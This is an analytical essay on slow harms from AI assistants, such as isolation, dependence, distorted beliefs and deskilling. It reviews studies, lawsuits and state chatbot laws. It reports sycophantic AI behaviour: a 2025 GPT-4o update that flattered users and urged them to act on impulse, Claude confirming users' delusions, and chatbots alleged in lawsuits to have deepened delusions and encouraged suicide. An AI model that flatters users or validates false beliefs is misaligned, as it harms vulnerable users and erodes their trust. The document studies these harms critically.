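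These difficulties affect how organisations divide up their work. A team can reproduce a bad reply, fix it and close the ticket, but a worry that takes six months to investigate may not be any team's responsibility. Li and colleagues argue that this encourages the mistake of concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable. Sampling longer conversations doesn't solve the problem if the evaluators grade only the last reply in each.

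Li and colleagues offer mechanisms to investigate, not proof that assistants cause accumulative harms. They don't rank these harms above catastrophic ones or claim that the two are equally severe. Their main contrast is with nuclear conflict and engineered pathogens, so applying it to suicides extends their argument, although their definition does mention identifiable incidents. They also warn against using concern about trajectories to justify unlimited surveillance, because a company may have to store sensitive conversations to detect a pattern in them.

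They think the main objection is that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products. They propose matching the evidence to the product, so that a persistent personal adviser needs much more testing than a tool for one isolated task. That seems reasonable, but a harder problem is that a company with no record of harm can't tell whether the harm is absent or just unseen. Trajectory neglect can explain why a company has so little evidence of slow harm, but the company can't use it to work out how much harm there is.

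Perfect measurement would remove the difficulty of tracing slow harms to their causes, so this difficulty mostly explains the neglect of those harms rather than justifying it. It may excuse an assistant from telling Teresa that it has made her lonely, but a company should still study whether its assistant makes users lonely.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such failure. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It aimed to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

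The second statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what probably went wrong in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

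The safety tests that could have blocked the release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how its models answered high-stakes questions, including ones about suicide and health. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The ordinary tests of behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

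This fits trajectory neglect well in one respect, since OpenAI checked what its models told people in danger but had no corresponding check for reliance. But its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec already discouraged it. The evidence for the launch was numerical, though, and a reviewer with a deadline will find that easier to defend than the negative impressions of a few people.

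The flattery was also easy to see. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and was changing the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had contacted him about the story. The episode is therefore a poor example of a harm that nobody can observe. It is more worrying as a near miss, because a slightly less flattering version might have passed the same tests and stayed in use for months.

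In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI admits that it relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply at the time, and Teresa would presumably have given one to most of the replies that kept her at home.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The episode is therefore better evidence of how the company worked in early 2025 than of how it works now.

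### Deaths and declines in court

A death makes a lawsuit simpler because it has a date, a cause that a coroner can certify, and relatives with a legal right to sue. Lawyers can show a jury the last messages before the death and ask what the company should have done. They must still prove that the company's conduct contributed to the death, which is hard, but no one disputes the family's loss.

If Teresa sued, she would have to name an injury, and turning down a promotion isn't obviously one. She would also have to show what her year would have been like without the assistant, which would be hard because her closest friend moved away in March, and that could also explain her decline. She couldn't easily say when the injury happened, which matters because the law limits how long people can wait to sue. The legal costs would probably exceed any damages. A court could take her decline seriously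 and still reject her case, and she might not find a lawyer to bring it.

Most of the best-known cases therefore involve deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed her to proceed under strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. The judge did not rule on whether the design was defective. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed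 the case, with 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen it. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

The Raine family's suit is still pending. In February 2026 a California court grouped it with eleven other cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a count of eight of the cases, taken from the motion behind that order. Five alleged wrongful death, of people aged 16 to 48, and three did not, so plaintiffs can sue without a death. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) also lists gradual harms among the group's allegations, including reinforced delusions and psychological deterioration.

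By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, as The San Francisco Focal reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect it from the stricter rules on products. The families argue that the company designed a defective product by putting emotional intimacy before safety. If courts treat ChatGPT as a product, a plaintiff alleging slow harm can challenge design choices, such as its default warmth, without identifying a single reply that caused the harm. The cases are at an early stage. Lawyers told the judge in July that there could be 50 or more cases, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years.

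One of the newer lawsuits shows how a case about gradual harm can come to center on an emergency. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and drew him into increasingly dark ideas. In late March 2026, according to the suit, Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, and ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. He died in April. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, much of the harm came before March, but the failures that would be clearest to a jury came after he asked that question.

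Some survivors have also sued. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His case also includes an acute event, because he says ChatGPT encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced the Habib suit and two others over mental health harms that the users survived.

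Other plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have warned the police. In September 2026, people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed thirty complaints against the company. Families of seven other victims had sued in April over its failure to notify law enforcement, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a third case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the proceedings. The ruling concerned overlap with the state cases, not who was at fault, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role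 won't be halted* (2026).

Gradual harm sometimes reaches a jury. Since 2021, thousands of suits have alleged that the negligent design of social media platforms causes depression and anxiety in young people. Jury selection in the first test trial began on 27 January 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). A jury has since applied the logic of product liability to algorithmic design, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*. But the first trial came about five years after the first suits, and doctors can diagnose depression and anxiety. It would be much harder to prove that someone had lost friends or become less skilled.

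State governments may have an easier route to suing over slow harms, because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public can argue from what the company said and knew, without reconstructing one user's decline. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mention harm to critical thinking in their complaints and cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to build dependency. Even so, most examples in the complaints involve physical harm or things that could lead to it, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice.

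### What the statutes require

Legislators have also found it easier to agree about crises. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content involving suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* points out that the statute doesn't specify how operators should find out a user's age.

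From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires operators to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and a description of the protocols. Operators don't have to report how many users became isolated or reliant. The number of referrals doesn't measure safety, since it could rise because more users were in danger, detection had improved, or the chatbot had begun referring everyone who mentioned a bad day to a crisis line.

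An earlier draft of the bill went further on slow harm. According to a legislative analysis of that version, it would have stopped operators from encouraging people to use the chatbot more and from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. It would also have required outside audits and made operators remind all users, not just minors, every three hours that the chatbot was artificial. According to a later analysis, amendments limited the repeated reminders to known minors and replaced the audits with self-reporting, and some supporters withdrew their backing. The final law includes the crisis protocol but not the rules on engagement.

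New York acted earlier. Article 47 of its General Business Law, as enacted in 2025, requires operators of AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. During a continuing conversation, operators must also notify users, adults as well as minors, at least every three hours that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators don't have to file annual reports. The notices may or may not help people who talk to a companion all night, but someone like Teresa, who has forty fairly short conversations a week, would rarely see one.

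The newer statutes, Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, do more to address slow harm. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes them as a next generation of rules that extends to design and engagement optimisation. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and protocols for eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), both states restrict manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, which California doesn't, and both require operators to publish their suicide protocols online.

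Oregon also lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A fixed sum could matter a good deal for slow harm, because someone who can show that an operator broke a rule may not have to put a dollar value on months of growing isolation. Other states have addressed narrower problems; Tennessee, for example, has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

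MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. The laws broadly agree on crisis protocols but differ on how often reminders appear and who sees them. It isn't always clear which products the laws cover. MultiState notes that Washington and Oregon struggled to distinguish a companion from a customer service bot. A general-purpose assistant that someone gradually begins to confide in is similarly hard to classify.

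### Do crisis rules mainly protect companies?

A cynic might say that crisis rules exist for the company's benefit. A helpline number is easy to display, and the company can later tell a jury that it did so. The lawsuits punish companies far more for missing emergencies than for missing loneliness, and California will soon require companies to count their referrals. A company that cared only about its legal position would therefore give out helpline numbers generously and give little attention to slower harms.

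Fear of liability explains the more intrusive measures less well. A company that only wanted to protect itself might prefer to know as little as possible about its users. OpenAI monitors conversations, has people review them and sometimes calls the police, which makes it easier for plaintiffs to argue that it knew of a danger and should have acted. The Tumbler Ridge families allege something close to this. Trusted Contact carries a similar risk, since any failure to send a notification could lead to a lawsuit. A company that expects lawsuits anyway might still decide that these measures are worth it, so they don't prove good intentions.

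The timing doesn't show whether lawsuits prompted OpenAI to act, either. OpenAI was testing its models' answers about suicide by early May 2025, before the Raines sued it but after Garcia had sued Character.AI.

A rule can protect a company and also save a life. A man who calls a crisis line because ChatGPT showed him the number is no worse off if the company's lawyers wanted it there. The company's motives matter more when its interests differ from the user's. They differ over needless referrals, which do the company almost no harm but teach users to ignore the number. They differ much more over slow harm, because a suicide is a disaster for the company as well as the family, while a user who talks to the assistant forty times a week may look like a satisfied customer.

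This is roughly why Vecchione and colleagues want to hold companies accountable for design and incentives, not just for how they respond to crises. They recruited only people who already relied on assistants for support, so their study can't show how common the problem is, and they didn't compare companies with different incentives. OpenAI has also committed to not optimising for time that does users no good. Still, the cynic's point about self-interest may help to explain why companies have done so much less about the users who never reach a crisis, even though it is a poor objection to crisis rules, which would be worth having whatever the motive.

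## How strong is the evidence that assistants cause slow harms?

Researchers have good evidence that a few weeks with a friendly assistant can make people more attached to it. The evidence that assistants make people lonelier is weaker, and the average effects are small. Evidence on whether assistants lead people to form false beliefs or stop using their own judgement comes mostly from conversation logs and short experiments. The best trials on skills show people failing to learn something new, which isn't quite the same as losing an ability they had.

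It is hard to show that assistants cause slow harms. Teresa may have started using her assistant because she was already lonely, a possibility that researchers call reverse causation. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning people at random to use the assistant or not, so that the groups start out equally lonely on average. But few people will let a researcher choose their habits for a year, so trials tend to last weeks, and the studies long enough to detect a slow harm are mostly surveys.

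### Loneliness and dependence

The largest trial tested the effects of making an assistant behave more like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned people to them. Compared with people who had a cold version, those with a warm one felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by almost 6 points.

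The conversation topic affected reliance more than the assistant's personality did. A warm version raised reliance by nearly 3 points, while assigning people to talk about emotional matters instead of politics raised it by nearly 9. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level of warmth.

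People grew more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a signal of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The pattern falls far short of a diagnosis, since someone could fit it by feeling slightly sadder at the end of each chat and slightly more bored during it.

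After a month, people who used the warm versions had the same emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, as people who used the cold ones. The margin of error makes an average difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics. This may be because talking about politics helped people, since the emotional group looked much like a separate group who had only one conversation all month. But people weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so that comparison is only suggestive.

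Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one kind of AI with another. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, instead assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, but these were mostly good.

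This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Only 155 people finished across the two groups, and a simple comparison of groups that small will usually miss a difference much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in each group. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, a reasonable precaution that may have kept people from growing attached.

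Even so, their word-game group improved on earlier work. In the 28-day trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people, everyone used ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare kinds of use but couldn't show how people would have fared without a chatbot.

### What happened when people gave up AI

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary use. They paid people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, for their own reasons, to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and felt better supported. The difference in loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations during the experiment and 0.16 two weeks after it ended, when everyone was free to use AI again.

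In about 8 per cent of the written answers, participants described asking a friend, relative or colleague something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking their family for recipes. If that explains the result, people can lose human contact even if they don't treat an assistant as a companion. Teresa's questions about what to cook might have mattered as much as her late-night conversations.

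The effect was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but it did not depend on their daily minutes of use. We would expect this if an assistant slowly replaces the habit of asking other people. However, account age wasn't randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. People can also probably recall when they opened an account more accurately than they can estimate their daily minutes, so measurement error may have hidden a real effect of time spent.

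The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. The two-week group earned an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group earned less than $6. If the money had cheered people up, however, it should have improved their emotional state, which did not change significantly. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, but Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results. They had planned the experiment to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, so a repeat could easily find nothing.

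Two features of the study may have made the effect look smaller than it is. Nearly a fifth of the people who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they weren't supposed to. And only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which may have excluded those who depended on it most.

### Studies that last a year

Repeated surveys can help researchers check for reverse causation by showing which change tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more,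 but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI and more surprising that doing so may make them lonelier. Both could be true of Teresa. But the evidence that AI use increases loneliness depends on which measure of loneliness one trusts, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

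Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later, and those who stayed engaged reported slightly lower wellbeing. The link between early use and lower wellbeing, through continued use, was only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because users were spending less time with other people. But they measured that time only in the second survey, together with wellbeing, so feeling low could equally have led people to spend less time with others and more with the app.

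A smaller study suggests that the reason for using an assistant matters more than the amount. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, recorded why 114 adults used AI and measured problematic use a year later, defined as use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. People with stronger motives of any kind, even practical ones, scored higher. Overall motivation one standard deviation higher was associated with a score about 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale. Using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties accounted for most of this link, and frequency of use accounted for much less.

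If Suh and colleagues are right, a company that watched only for heavy use would miss many of the people in trouble. But part of their result may come from how they measured problematic use, because the scale includes turning to AI for relief from helplessness or anxiety. They also measured problematic use only once, so it may have been there from the beginning. Levels of problematic use were also low, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint.

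Suh and colleagues studied people from a 2024 experiment that had assigned some of them to five weeks of daily social and emotional conversations with an AI. A year later, the researchers found no reliable difference between those people and the ones who had carried on as usual. A group of 114 is too small to rule out a modest lasting effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

### Who takes part and who drops out

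Long studies lose participants, and those who leave may differ from those who stay.

| Study | Length | Participants at the start | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | 625 | 80% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | 183 | 85% |
| Kirk and colleagues, month-long trial | Four weeks | 2,028 | 89% |
| Suh and colleagues | One year | 149 | 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About one year | 1,182 | 37% |

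In the Character.AI survey, the heaviest users and the happiest people were less likely to return. The survey understates the harm if the heavy users left because they were doing badly, and overstates it if they left because they had become busy with other things. Most of the dropout occurred because about 60 per cent of the original participants had stopped using the website that recruited them. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout statistically, but this can't fully account for unmeasured differences.

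The people who dropped out of Suh and colleagues' study were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition than those who stayed. Such dropout is a particular problem for research on slow harm, which may fall mainly on a vulnerable minority. The average for those who stayed could look fine even if some of those who left were in serious difficulty.

A study's sample can also be unrepresentative. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, and found that difficulty with self-control was the most common kind of concern. People usually join r/ChatbotAddiction because they are having trouble with their use, so the posts can help show what that trouble feels like but not how common it is.

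### How reliance grows

The 18 people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed weren't typical either, but interviews and diaries can show the order in which things happened, which most surveys don't. Most participants started with ordinary tasks for work or school. They moved on to asking for relationship advice, then to venting and working through their feelings, often without noticing the change. Some sessions lasted four hours, and some people kept the chatbot open while they cooked or worked.

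Several participants found it hard to stop using the chatbot. Its replies tended to end with another question, and one participant eventually told it to shut up. A man who had created a romantic companion noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back. Others noticed that the chatbot flattered them and wrote standing instructions telling it not to, but they had to keep correcting it. Vecchione and colleagues point out that people find it hardest to correct the chatbot when they are upset, which is when they most need an honest answer.

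The same people also valued the chatbot because it was cheap, answered at once, didn't judge them and helped them put feelings into words. Most used it to fill gaps, such as when a therapist wasn't available or a worry seemed too small to take to a friend. One participant said that having somewhere to vent had made him feel much less lonely. But another felt worse after a chatbot's questions and needed to talk to her therapist to work through the feelings they had raised.

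### Evidence of benefit

Experiments support some of these accounts. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compares a session with an AI companion to talking to a person, watching videos and doing nothing, and also follows people through a week of use. De Freitas, who led this work, summarises its results in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief came back each day for a week but did not build up.

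Short-term relief is compatible with the loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. A conversation may make someone feel better for an evening even if having such conversations regularly leaves them with less company. Researchers who only ask how people feel right after a chat would miss that longer-term effect.

De Freitas reviews other evidence on both sides. In one six-week study, college students with a wellness companion improved in wellbeing compared with students without one. In another, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. He also cites a survey in which 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. Nobody can check what those users would otherwise have done. But if even a few are right, a company that pushed lonely people away from its assistant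 could cause an acute harm while trying to prevent a slow one.

### Distorted beliefs

The largest study of beliefs, *Who's in Charge?*, looks at conversations rather than following people over time. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude to rate its own conversations with the public from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the person as none, mild, moderate or severe.

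The researchers rated the distortion of a user's beliefs as mild when the assistant let a small factual error pass, moderate when it validated a questionable belief, and severe when it confirmed a delusion or made up information. They found potential for severe distortion in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude seldom invented the falsehood and much more often agreed with one the user had brought up, such as one user's idea that family members and intelligence agencies were following him. It sometimes replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In most of the patterns they identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

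They also looked for signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief, and found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most showed no regret. The researchers think this figure is probably too low, because users may not come back and tell Claude what they did.

None of this shows how much Claude contributed. A man who already believes that his neighbours are spying on him may tell an assistant so, and the transcript can't show what he would have believed without the assistant. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case could still be rated severe, or a severe one moderate.

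In a separate set of conversations where users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is the more worrying finding for anyone who trains models on user ratings, and it fits OpenAI's account of what went wrong with its GPT-4o update. The share of such conversations rose during 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether Claude changed or different people began leaving feedback.

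Experiments on sycophancy provide better evidence of cause. Vecchione and colleagues cite work by Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident, with effects that lasted at least a week. People were also worse at spotting a chatbot's bias when it favoured their own side. These effects are much milder than a delusion that ends someone's marriage. Researchers can't ethically try to produce such a delusion, so evidence about the worst cases will probably keep coming from logs, clinics and courts.

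### Surrendered judgement

*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes two kinds of surrendered judgement: letting the assistant decide what is right or wrong, and letting it decide what to do. Severe potential for each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked whether a partner was abusive and accepted Claude's answer. Others sent messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actions that users regretted in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and no sign that users had adopted moral judgements that weren't their own.

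About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. People have always deferred to doctors and family, and the researchers count deference as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with the person's values.

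Rating conversations one at a time can miss a pattern that builds across them, as Teresa's case shows. Most of her conversations resemble one of the study's examples of mild potential, asking whether to send a message now. But the study's description of severe potential fits someone who hands over many decisions in different parts of her life, and by May that may well include Teresa.

An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) followed people over a longer period and found that continued exposure to sycophantic AI made them less satisfied with their real-world social interactions and less inclined to take their problems to close friends and family. This is good evidence that an assistant can change whom people ask for advice, but weaker evidence that people surrender their judgement to it, because someone can consult an AI instead of her sister and still make up her own mind.

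Zhao and colleagues provide one more hint. In their experiment, some people went without AI for two weeks. Two weeks after it ended, those people felt more autonomous and more competent than the others, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant when the experiment ended. The feeling may have taken time to develop, or the result may be partly chance.

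### Lost skills

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. That loss seems to do them little harm. Losing a skill matters more when someone needs it to check the machine's work or wanted to learn it.

Doctors have to check an AI tool's output, but some evidence suggests that using one can weaken the skills they need to do so. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which Ehsan and colleagues found that immediate gains in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without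 the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. A change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The result also may not carry over to an assistant like ChatGPT, because the tool highlights images and doesn't converse.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a large randomised experiment in which some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students had access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48 per cent better in practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it, than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm, which gives some support to OpenAI's maths-tutor example.

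Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. These effects are much larger than anything in the trials on loneliness, and they come from tests rather than self-reports. Both experiments show that people learn less when an assistant does the work, but they were too short to show whether an experienced programmer gets worse over two years of using one.

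### The four harms in order

This ranking is by how well researchers have shown that assistants cause each harm, not by how bad the harm is.

1. **Loneliness and dependence.** Several randomised trials have lasted for weeks, and surveys have followed people for a year. The evidence that warmth increases attachment is solid. The claim that ordinary use makes people lonelier rests mainly on one experiment with a small effect, and no trial has shown that assistants cause dependence of a kind a clinician would treat.
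2. **Lost skills.** This comes a close second, and would come first if the question were only whether people learn less with an assistant. Evidence that practised skills fade over months is mostly observational.
3. **Distorted beliefs.** Experiments have shown that flattery can make views more extreme for at least a week. For the delusions that worry people most, there are logs and case reports but no comparison with similar people who didn't use an assistant.
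4. **Surrendered judgement.** Researchers can count how often people hand over a decision, but they can seldom tell whether the person would object on reflection. Until someone follows the same users for months and asks them, it will be hard to distinguish this harm from taking advice.

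## Should an assistant act on slow harm at all?

An assistant should act on slow harm, but mostly by changing its own behaviour. It shouldn't flatter a user into staying or feed a false belief, even if each reply does little harm on its own. It may also tell her about a pattern she might have missed. The case for trying to correct how she lives is much weaker, and it gets weaker the more closely the assistant would have to watch her.

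The argument for action has four premises:

1. Some slow harms are serious.
2. The assistant can make them better or worse.
3. The person would want someone to address the harm.
4. The remedy would do less damage than the harm.
5. So the assistant should act.

It is easy to accept that the harm is serious for the man who leaves his wife over a false belief, but harder for most users, because the average effects in the trials are small. Someone who wants to act on a particular person's behalf needs evidence about that person.

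The premise that the assistant can affect the harm assumes both that the assistant contributes to it and that it could undo the harm by saying something. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least for warmth and attachment, but almost nobody has tested the second.

Whether a person would want help depends on the kind of help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a view on which interference is justified if all of us would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, we know that people get depressed, so we might all agree to short-term interventions against suicide. Most people would probably also agree to a friend telling them that they had drifted, but far fewer would agree to a company monitoring them for it.

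The harm an intervention can do varies in the same way. A gentle question does little harm even if the assistant is wrong about the user, but refusing to talk after midnight could do a lot.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone may want help with her loneliness, but from her sister rather than from a program she uses for spreadsheets. The argument also needs the premise that the harm is the assistant's business, which depends largely on how much the assistant helped to cause it.

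### The case for leaving people alone

The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. He put the burden of proof on those who want to interfere with adults of sound mind, but for children he put it on those who resist interference.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) distinguishes two arguments for this presumption. The practical argument is that a policy of allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The other is that people have a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates even when it works. The practical argument is especially strong against intervention by an assistant, which has only what a user types to go on. If Teresa stops mentioning her friends, the assistant can't tell whether she has stopped seeing them.

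Mill's objection doesn't apply to everything an assistant might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will do her good. Asking Teresa whether she misses singing hardly interferes with her liberty. Deliberately giving her poor advice so that she will rely on the assistant less does interfere with her autonomy, because it deceives her. This is worse than refusing to help, though it may look gentler. Askell and Carlsmith rule it out for Claude, which may decline to help but shouldn't pass off a weaker answer as its best.

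A related worry is that the assistant will impose one idea of a good life. Philosophers distinguish weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose to reach their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends. If Teresa wants close friends but is going about it badly, advice on how to keep them is at most weak paternalism. If she would rather stay in, pressing her to go out is strong paternalism, and the assistant would need to know why going out is better than what she prefers.

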